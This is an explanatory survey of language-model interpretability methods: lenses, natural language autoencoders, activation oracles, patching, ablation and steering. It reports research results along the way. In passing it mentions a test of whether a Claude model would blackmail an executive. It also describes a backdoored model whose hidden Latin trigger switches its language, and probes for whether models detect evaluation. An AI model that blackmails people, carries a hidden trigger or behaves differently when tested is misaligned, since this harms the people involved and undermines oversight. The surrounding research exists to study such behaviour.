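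In Sonnet 4.5, the lens gives meaningful words from about 38% to 92% depth. Before that it gives mostly noise, and after that it gives the next token. The early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or the averaged matrix may fail to read what they do contain. The team could not rule out either explanation.

To compare the lenses quantitatively, the team assembled six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. A lens succeeded if the concept appeared among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for rhymes and multilingual prompts. The score does not penalise irrelevant words among the top tokens, so it measures how often a lens finds a known concept but not how far to trust an unexpected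 one.

### Swapping one concept for another

A word can appear in the lens without the model using it. To find out whether the model does, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activation and watched the answer. Each row of W_U·J_ℓ is a direction for one token. Call the directions for "spider" and "ant" v₁ and v₂, and write the activation as

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + r

where r is at right angles to both. The swap exchanges the two coefficients and leaves r alone:

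x′ = c₂v₁ + c₁v₂ + r

The prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

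Swapping the intermediate concept, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. If the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

The team also tested whether one swap works across many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 such relations, covering countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the lens, and number words did badly. A failed swap is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may not use the concept for that task, or it may represent the concept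 in a direction that the token's lens vector misses.

In another experiment, the team computed a difference-in-means probe direction for the unstated concept in each of 90 two-step questions. They split each direction into a combination of 25 lens vectors, which typically explained 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping along the lens-vector part changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. Most of a probe's direction may therefore track a concept while contributing little to the answer.

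The effect of a swap also depends on the task. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French" on a Spanish passage, the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, and the same pattern held over eight passages. A word's presence in the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model needs it for the task.

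The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific account in which information becomes conscious when many brain processes can use it at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the directions their lens finds have a similar role, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face post that reproduces a small example on an open model, also concludes that the results do not settle that question. The lens and the swaps work the same whether or not the comparison with the brain is accurate.

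A more practical limit is that the lens has one direction per token, so "blackmail" appears only as the fragment "black". To get directions for longer words, the team had Claude write passages leading up to each word, then averaged the activations at the ends of the passages. They subtracted the average for other words and corrected for how activations vary in general, which gave directions for about 12,700 words. This version found "photosynthesis" where the original gave "phot", but it sometimes jumped to the answer, as the tuned lens does. Neither version shows how concepts relate, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" leaves unclear what has eight legs.

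### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can express such relations. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, also at Anthropic, introduced a way to train a model to write them (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Here the input is an activation, and the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English.

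The system consists of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, and writes a description of the activation. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the description but not the activation. A learned linear map with an offset then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into x̂, an estimate of the original activation.

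Training minimises the average squared distance |x − x̂|² between the two, after scaling activations to length 1. The team reported quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary regression, but gradients do not pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the team trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those with lower reconstruction error more likely.

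An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input, so training began with supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated texts and listed what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each, and both copies trained on these lists. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. On Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

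In tests where the team knew what the activation should contain, descriptions also became more informative during training. Some gains were small, such as on a classification test where the score of the verbalizer for Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%.

### Why good reconstruction does not make every sentence true

The reconstruction score applies to a description as a whole, so a false sentence doesn't worsen the score if the reconstructor ignores it. A false sentence may even improve the score. For example, if a text is about a dynasty and the description names a king whom the text never mentions, the name can still move the estimate towards activations for royal history. The two copies could also come to use words with unusual meanings, because they train together and the reconstruction error doesn't penalize this.

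Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by rewriting the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow over training. These changes should have destroyed any information held in the exact wording. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but summarising also removes ordinary content.

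The descriptions contained many false claims. For example, the description for a prompt about a rhyming couplet quoted an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. To study these errors, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input text from the descriptions and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

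They then deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The differences were too noisy to use for verifying a single sentence. Repetition was a more practical guide, because claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

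All these checks compare the description with the input text, which anyone can read. A sentence such as "the model suspects a test" is about the model's internal state, so there is nothing to compare it with. To test such claims, the team edited descriptions and looked for changes in the model's behaviour. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the theme from rabbit to mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two estimates to the activation. The model then used the new rhyme about half the time.

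The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may have just promoted that word. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased how often Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers, and did so more than adding a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit did not include the new answer. But the original behaviour was fragile and appeared not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

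### Models that answer questions about activations

A researcher who already has a question about an activation may prefer to use an "activation oracle". Karvonen and colleagues gave this name in 2025 to a model that receives an activation and a question about it, such as what language the text is in. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle needs training examples with known answers. One way to get them is to instruct a model to behave in a certain way, such as talking about quantum mechanics, then record activations from the resulting conversation and use the instruction as the source of the answers.

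Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of this kind from their verbalizers. As a simpler alternative, they first trained a model to reproduce up to 50 tokens of the text before an activation, then trained it to answer questions. Both kinds of preparation helped, and the simpler one took less compute and often worked just as well.

Simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident answers that were made up. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The team had trained these oracles with a minimal recipe on one narrow dataset, so better training might reduce both problems.

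Errors caused by leading questions are harder to train away. If a researcher asks whether an activation represents the user as a Russian speaker, an oracle can guess "yes" from the question alone. It is stronger evidence if a verbalizer mentions Russian unprompted, though researchers still need to check the result with another method.

### Choosing between the methods

The choice between a lens and a verbalizer often depends on how much compute is available. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider impractical for every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A lens can cover every layer and position. One reasonable approach is to scan with a lens, get descriptions at the few positions that look interesting, and test the resulting idea by changing the activation. Anthropic's audits of Claude have used natural language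 autoencoders similarly, to generate hypotheses to check by other means.

All the methods in the table need access to the model's activations.

| Method | What else it needs | What it returns | How it typically errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The output matrix | A ranked list of tokens | Gives noise in early layers |
| Tuned lens | Text to train a map for each layer | A ranked list of tokens | Gives the expected output instead of intermediate steps |
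| Jacobian lens | Gradients on 10 to 1,000 texts | A ranked list of tokens the model is disposed to say | Breaks up or misses concepts that have no single token |
| Natural language autoencoder | Text, example summaries and the training of two model copies | A few short paragraphs | Adds invented details to a mostly correct theme |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers and the training of one model | An answer to a chosen question | Guesses from the wording of the question |

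## Changing activations: patching, ablation and steering

A probe can be highly accurate at detecting information that the model never uses. Even if a probe detects that a question is about France, the model may compute the answer "Paris" from something else. To test whether the model uses the information, a researcher changes the activation while the model runs on the same prompt and checks whether the answer changes.

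Patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Ablation removes all or part of an activation, and steering adds a direction to it.

### Patching: copying an activation between runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the activations.
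2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

For the residual stream after layer ℓ at position i, the third run makes the replacement

x_corrupted(ℓ, i) ← x_clean(ℓ, i)

and then continues as usual. The same procedure works for the output of a single attention head or MLP. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied activation contained information that determines the answer.

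Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a graded score. The usual one starts from the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"), and measures how much of the gap between the two prompts the patch closes:

recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside this range, and the scores of different patches need not add up to 1.

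A high recovery score for a residual-stream activation shows that the relevant information has reached that position by that layer, but not that the layer computed it. At the last token after the last layer, the score is always exactly 1 because only the output matrix is still to be applied. To find the components responsible, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching the residual stream first, then individual heads and MLPs. The last step is path patching, in which the copied value reaches only one chosen later component. This can show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head.

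### Sufficiency and necessity

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same component. Take a model that computes its answer from components A and B, and patch only A:

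| How the model uses A and B | Clean A into the corrupted run | Corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | No effect, since B is still corrupted | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either one is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect, since B is still clean |

Someone who only denoises would miss A in the first case, and someone who only noises would miss it in the second.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron promotes "Prize" when both words are present. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value already reflects the clean head and words, so copying it into the corrupted run restores the answer even though the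 head and words stay corrupted. Denoising therefore shows that the neuron is sufficient only given everything that went into its saved value.

Studies also differ in which direction they patch in by default. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, uses noising, with the preferred answer as the clean text and the dispreferred answer as the corrupted text. A normalised score of 1 in this library means that the patch completely removed the preference, whereas a 1 in the recovery formula means that the patch restored the behaviour.

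### Choosing the corrupted prompt

Patching only detects components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre traces how the model handles the landmark, while translating the prompt into Italian traces where the model represents the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" traces which fact about the landmark the model looks up. If one prompt names Angela Merkel and the other names Joe Biden, patching will miss any component that recognises political leaders in general, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

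The two prompts also need the same number of tokens, or position i will refer to different words. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the clean prompt's key words avoids this problem. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the words. When they patched groups of five neighbouring MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual questions, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which almost disappeared with word replacement. Across group sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

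Zhang and Nanda traced part of the problem to how noise affects attention. They used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads placed an average of 58% of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they placed 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". With word replacement, the heads kept their normal pattern and attended to the other name. Noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, though they tested only models of up to 6 billion parameters.

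The choice of which word to corrupt also matters. Corrupting the second "John" revealed only one of the three name movers in most versions of the test, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in almost every version. So a component's absence from one patching map is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Choosing the metric

The logit difference is a more consistent measure than the probability of the right answer, because the change in probability depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%, so the same contribution from a head would look negligible in one prompt and decisive in another.

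Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right name had a probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points. The logit difference detected a head that suppresses the right name, but probability did not. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only if a patch changes the top answer.

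The logit difference ignores components that raise both names equally, which is usually desirable. But it can also improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the worked example, a patch that damages the model until "Paris" and "Rome" have equal logits gives a difference of 0 and a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33, though it has restored nothing about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes almost no extra compute once the model has run.

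### Gradient approximations

Each patch takes a separate run, so testing every layer and token position of a long prompt can take thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that the logit difference changes in a straight line as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean value:

LD_patched − LD_corrupted ≈ (x_clean − x_corrupted) · ∂LD/∂x

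The method uses two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass through the corrupted run to get the gradients. The estimate can be poor where the model is strongly nonlinear between the two activation values. A more careful variant averages the gradient over several points between them.

The approximation is most useful for deciding what to patch. In a study of short-term and long-term preferences, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the averaged-gradient variant on one set of prompts and actual patching on another. Both methods ranked the attention part of layer 24 above every other attention part. Because the prompts and methods differed, this agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method.

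### Ablation: removing an activation or a direction

Ablation needs only one prompt. Its three common forms are:

- Zero ablation: x ← 0
- Mean ablation: x ← x̄, where x̄ is the average activation over a dataset
- Projection: x ← x − (u · x) u, where u is a unit direction

Zero ablation is simple, but zero has no special meaning for most components. If a head's output always includes a constant vector that later layers rely on, zeroing the output removes that constant along with the information being studied. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies between inputs. Both methods still remove everything specific to the prompt, including the fact that it is in English and about a landmark, so Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching in most situations. Ablation remains useful when no matched prompt exists, or for testing whether a component matters at all.

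Projection is more selective. In the toy example from the section on probes, the direction was u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the new activation (2, 2, 5) had a score of 2.8. Projecting out u gives

(2, 2, 5) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.32, −0.24, 5)

The new score is 0, and everything at right angles to u is unchanged.

A score of 0 does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent or neutral. The average score in the toy data was 4.8 for class A and −0.2 for class B, so projection gives every activation a score typical of class B. For a neutral value, one can use mean ablation along a single direction, which sets the score to the overall average, 2.3, and turns the activation into (1.7, 1.6, 5).

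Later blocks can also use information from other token positions to write the concept back along u after it has been projected out at one layer. Removing the direction throughout the model therefore means projecting it out after every block. If the concept occupies several directions, removing u everywhere still leaves part of the concept in place.

### Steering: adding a direction

Steering changes the activation by

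x ← x + α · L · u

where L is the average length of activations at that layer and α is the strength. Including L makes strengths comparable between layers and models. Many studies instead multiply an unscaled vector by a coefficient, so a coefficient of 50 in one study can be a smaller change than a coefficient of 5 in another.

In the toy example, subtracting the full difference in means, (3, 4, 0), from (2, 2, 5) gives (−1, −2, 5) and lowers the score from 2.8 to −2.2. The new score is lower than that of either training activation in class B, because the score fell by 5, the full distance between the class averages, and the activation started well below the average of class A. The four training activations have an average length of about 3.6, so this is a strength of about −1.4. A strength of −0.5 would have lowered the score to 1.0, which is enough to bring it below the probe's threshold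 of 2.3.

Projection gives every activation the same score. Steering shifts every score by the same amount, so it can push an activation that already scores low far outside the range the model normally produces.

Researchers also have to specify the tokens and layers at which they add the steering vector. They may add it at one prompt token, at every token of a phrase, or at every token that the model writes. Adding it at several layers produces a larger total change than the stated strength suggests, because the additions accumulate in the stream.

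### Steering a model's preferences with emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to test whether their emotion vectors influence what Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. The model chose between every pair of activities in both orders, for 4,032 comparisons. They determined each choice by comparing the logits of "A" and "B", then converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted scored 2,465, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

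They first looked for correlations by asking the model how it would feel about each activity and measuring how strongly the emotion vectors were active on the tokens that described it. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher Elo scores (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" more tended to have lower ones (r = −0.74). These correlations could arise even if the model used neither vector to choose. For example, descriptions of pleasant activities could activate "blissful" while the model chose based on something else about them.

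To test causation, they split the activities into two halves and steered only one half. They added an emotion vector at strength 0.5 to the middle-layer activations of the tokens describing those activities, then repeated all the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time against a given alternative would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

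They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors and found that the vectors' steering effects were closely related to their original correlations with preference (r = 0.85). This is stronger evidence than the two headline changes, because the effects wouldn't have followed the correlations if any added vector of that length had disturbed the choices in the same way. General confusion would also have pulled popular activities down and unpopular ones up, which should roughly cancel in the average.

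The result tells us more about pleasant and unpleasant emotions in general than about bliss in particular. Vectors for emotions that a language model rated as more positive tended to correlate more positively with preference (r = 0.76). Some of the 212 points may also come from steering so strongly that the model lost track of what the activity was. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe the fraud, it still refused with the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.1. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud.

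### Too much strength, and random directions

Increasing the steering strength usually increases the intended effect until the model's output starts to degrade. Rios-Sialer and colleagues got their largest shift towards long-term answers with a coefficient of 50, which multiplied the relative odds of such answers by about 3.4. At 60, text quality declined.

Incoherent output can also distort the measurement. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. At the highest strength, 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. Such replies don't contain the intended wrong answer, so they count as failures to steer, and the model looks more resistant than it is. The researchers also fine-tuned versions of the models to report steering, and these stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often. Researchers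 should therefore report steering results at several strengths and measure fluency separately.

Even fluent output can change for reasons unrelated to the concept. The standard control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer and positions. If they shift the answer as much as the concept vector does, the effect comes from disturbing the model rather than from the chosen direction. One random vector is too few, because its effect might be unusually large or small. With 100, a researcher can check whether the concept vector's effect stands out from the distribution of random effects.

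Fonseca Rivera and Africa used this control to study how a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B detects steering. When they added a concept vector at layer 28 of 42, the model's average probability of reporting it was 0.50. Adding the same vector directly at layer 41 gave 0.33, compared with 0.31 for random noise of the same length. Without the noise control, 0.33 might have looked like a weaker version of the same effect.

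Random vectors are a fairly weak control, however, because in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any particular direction the model uses. A stronger control is a difference in means for an unrelated concept, which points in a direction where real activations vary. If a vector for "formal text" shifts a model's preferences as much as one for "blissful" does, the "blissful" result provides little evidence about emotion.

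### When later layers undo the change

An intervention can fail because later layers compensate for it. For example, when researchers ablate a name mover head in GPT-2, backup heads that normally contribute little start to copy the name. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, removing it would then lower the difference by only 0.6, so ablation would reveal the head but greatly understate its normal contribution.

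Steering can fade in a similar way. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate their emotions after each sentence. They trained linear probes to predict these ratings and steered with the probes' weights. Steering at a single layer had no effect on the ratings, and probes at later layers showed that the added happiness disappeared within a few layers. When they steered across a span of seven layers, the change lasted to the output.

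Bigelow and colleagues conclude that later layers corrected the intervention, but a difference-in-means vector worked at a single layer, which suggests another explanation. A probe's weights can include coordinates that only cancel unrelated variation, such as formality in the earlier example, so later layers may never have processed the change as happiness. Reading the concept at each later layer, as the team did, shows where an effect disappears but not why.

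Later layers can also transform an added vector without cancelling it. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's fine-tuned Gemma, different concept vectors turned towards one shared direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41. The original vector did little when they added it at layer 41 because, by that layer, the model was responding to a different vector, which the layers in between had produced.

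### Effects that vary, reverse or spread

A steering vector with a clear average effect can still fail on many inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues reported that the effects of steering vectors varied widely between inputs, and that for some concepts steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. For example, a vector that raises a score by 2 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 30% has an average effect of +1.1. Reports should therefore include the share of inputs on which the score moved the wrong way.

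Later experiments also found that steering often fails in individual cases. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's factual test, the five models without the extra fine-tuning gave the intended wrong answer in only 14% to 33% of trials, averaged over six steering strengths. Some of the failures were incoherent replies at high strength, so the failure rate doesn't measure only how inputs differ.

Steering one concept often changes others too. In Bigelow and colleagues' study, steering towards sadness also raised the model's ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. Steering one emotion tended to affect another more when the two were closer in a map built from the model's own ratings (r = 0.65). Difference-in-means vectors had smaller side effects than probe weights, but also a smaller maximum effect on the intended emotion.

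Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether their vectors had picked up events from the stories used to build them. They steered the model with the vectors and asked, "What just happened?" The model did not invent a plot and generally replied that it had no context. This kind of check takes little effort and tests whether a vector contains more than its label suggests.

### Patching one direction and the dormant-pathway problem

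Instead of copying a whole activation, a researcher can copy only its component along a direction u. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, the formula is

x_B ← x_B + (u · x_A − u · x_B) u

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can succeed even when the model does not use the concept at that location, so success does not prove that u represents the concept.

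For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 for both prompts. Then x_A = (1, 0) and x_B = (−1, 0), and replacing all of x_B with x_A does not change the output. Patching only along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2 does. The dot products of x_A and x_B with u are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds (1, 1) to x_B and produces (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, which changes the output.

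The first coordinate differed between the prompts, and the second affected the output. The model never connects the two in normal runs. Makelov and colleagues call the second a dormant direction because it can change the output but is inactive on these prompts.

The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction that changes the output most, since it can find such combinations by itself. Makelov and colleagues ran such a search on the hidden neurons of an MLP in GPT-2, using the John-and-Mary task. Patching along the direction it found reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) contrasts this with patching the whole MLP, which increased the logit difference by 8%.

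Patches to MLP neurons are especially prone to this illusion. With four neurons per stream dimension, at least three quarters of the dimensions in an MLP's neuron space have no effect on what it writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion, and they found a direction there that passed further tests of its role.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They mainly objected to the test that Makelov and colleagues had used to identify illusory directions. This test removes the part of u that later weights ignore and checks whether patching along the remainder still works.

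Wu and colleagues applied the test to a small network from the original paper. For an input x, the network's hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. Only the third value carries the input to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the right direction. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that part gives only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction that both sides consider correct.

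Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The MLP patches flipped the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and added that a well-supported case would be an interesting finding about the network rather than a misleading one.

Their counterexample shows that the test can wrongly reject a direction. The original problem remains, because in the two-dimensional case the patched activation still has its effect through a value that neither prompt produces. The dormant direction can therefore be used to control the output, but it isn't reliable evidence of how the model normally reaches its answer.

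A simple check is to patch the whole activation at the same place. If that has no effect but patching one direction within it has a large effect, the direction needs more investigation. This comparison is not conclusive, because *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that even the direction Makelov and colleagues validated had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. Measuring the length of the change doesn't help either, because patching along one direction never moves the activation further than patching all of it.

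Steering can also produce activations that never occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes harmless cases from those that activate hidden pathways and change behaviour. Comparing steered activations with those from natural examples of the target concept can reveal a departure from the normal range, but testing whether it matters requires further interventions on the components that respond to it.

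## Choosing the token position: why the end of the prompt

A study that takes one activation per prompt usually takes it from the last prompt token, right before the model's reply. In a chat model, that token is often a colon or a line break from the template. Although the token itself doesn't express fear or harmfulness, there are good reasons to look for them there, and each reason has a limit.

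### The case for the last prompt token

One reason to choose the end of the prompt is that only the last token can attend to the entire prompt. In a chat prompt, though, the last token of the user's message can already attend to everything the user wrote, and the only tokens after it are template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. For chat prompts, then, this is a reason to choose a position near the end, but not specifically the last token.

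Another reason is that the model computes the first token of its reply from the last prompt token's position, so anything in the prompt that affects that first token must reach this position by the last layer. But when the model writes its tenth token, for example, its attention heads can read directly from the user's message, so information that matters only later in the reply doesn't have to pass through the last prompt token.

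The last prompt token is also the same token for every input. The residual stream there starts from the same embedding each time, so activations at that position can differ between prompts only because attention brought in different information. At a content word, a probe can succeed just by recognising the word. That may explain why the temporal-preference probe, which read the last word of each answer, reached 80% accuracy at the first layer.

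Finally, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a reading can serve as a prediction, and it takes only one pass through the prompt. Even when the model reasons in writing before it answers, researchers can sometimes decode its decision before the reasoning begins. The drawback is that the reading is the same for every reply to a given prompt. In a test of whether an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail an executive, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote six versions of the scenario and sampled fifty replies to each. That gives 300 replies but only six different activations at the end of the prompt. Those activations can help explain why one version leads to blackmail more often than another, but not why the model blackmails in only some of its replies to the same version.

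### Access does not guarantee gathering

The architecture lets the last prompt token attend to earlier tokens, but it doesn't guarantee that the model moves a given piece of information there. That depends on the trained attention heads, so a study has to show that it happens.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example of the difference in Gaperon-8B, a backdoored 32-layer model whose developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a certain nine-token Latin phrase. The team put the phrase at the end of English prompts and replaced its embeddings with noise, which kept the model in English. They then restored the clean activation at only the last position, one layer at a time. This had little effect at the earliest layers, and the switch to French came back gradually between layers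 3 and 7. Restoring all of the phrase's positions brought the switch back almost completely even at the earliest layers. The model therefore took several layers to collect the phrase's information at the last position, even though the phrase was only a few tokens away.

In longer prompts, information can take many more layers to reach the last token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 questions such as whether cooking a warm dinner for the family is a short-term or a long-term goal. They paired each prompt with one about a goal of the other kind, such as becoming a top chef, and patched the residual stream at each of the 34 token positions. In the early layers, the patches that changed the answer were at the words describing the goal. In the middle layers, patches at the words "short-term or long-term" in the question also had an effect. The effect concentrated at the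 last token only from about layer 20 of 36. Patching that token at layers 0 to 19 had no detectable effect on the answer, and between layers 20 and 27 the recovery rose from below 10% to roughly 80%. A probe might still decode something about the goal from the last token at layer 10, but that information does not determine the model's answer.

A last-token reading sometimes fails at most layers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates test prompts from ordinary user prompts. They computed it at the last token, as a difference in means over 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They scored the direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example of one class scores higher than a randomly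 chosen example of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

All six of their models reached an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In Nemotron-49B, however, the last-token AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance. When the team averaged the scores over all the prompt's tokens, the middle layers did separate the two kinds of prompt. This shows the risk of relying on a single position, but it doesn't prove that Nemotron's last token contains nothing about evaluation, because a new direction fitted to the last-token activations of those same prompts might have separated them.

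### The colon after "Assistant"

The best-known evidence for reading at the end of the prompt comes from a study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the format that Sofroniew and colleagues used, the last prompt token is the colon after "Assistant". They tested whether a reading there reflects the user's emotion or the emotion of the coming reply. The two emotions are often similar, so the team wrote eight messages in which they should differ. In one, a user cheerfully reports putting a whole retirement fund into a new cryptocurrency. In another, a user complains that the last response was useless.

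The researchers read the emotion vectors at the final punctuation of the user's message and at the colon, then averaged the readings over 20 tokens of the model's reply. The reply readings correlated with the colon readings at r = 0.87 and with the punctuation readings at r = 0.59. The readings at the two prompt positions were only weakly correlated with each other (r = 0.11). For instance, the "loving" vector was much more active at the colon than in the user's message in all eight conversations.

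The difference between the correlations, 0.87 at the colon and 0.59 at the user's punctuation, is suggestive but uncertain because it comes from only eight conversations. With eight independent data points, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.43 to 0.98 for the colon and from about −0.20 to 0.91 for the user's punctuation. Reading many emotion vectors on each conversation adds points to the scatter plot but doesn't add conversations, and readings of "sad" and "grieving" on the same text are far from independent.

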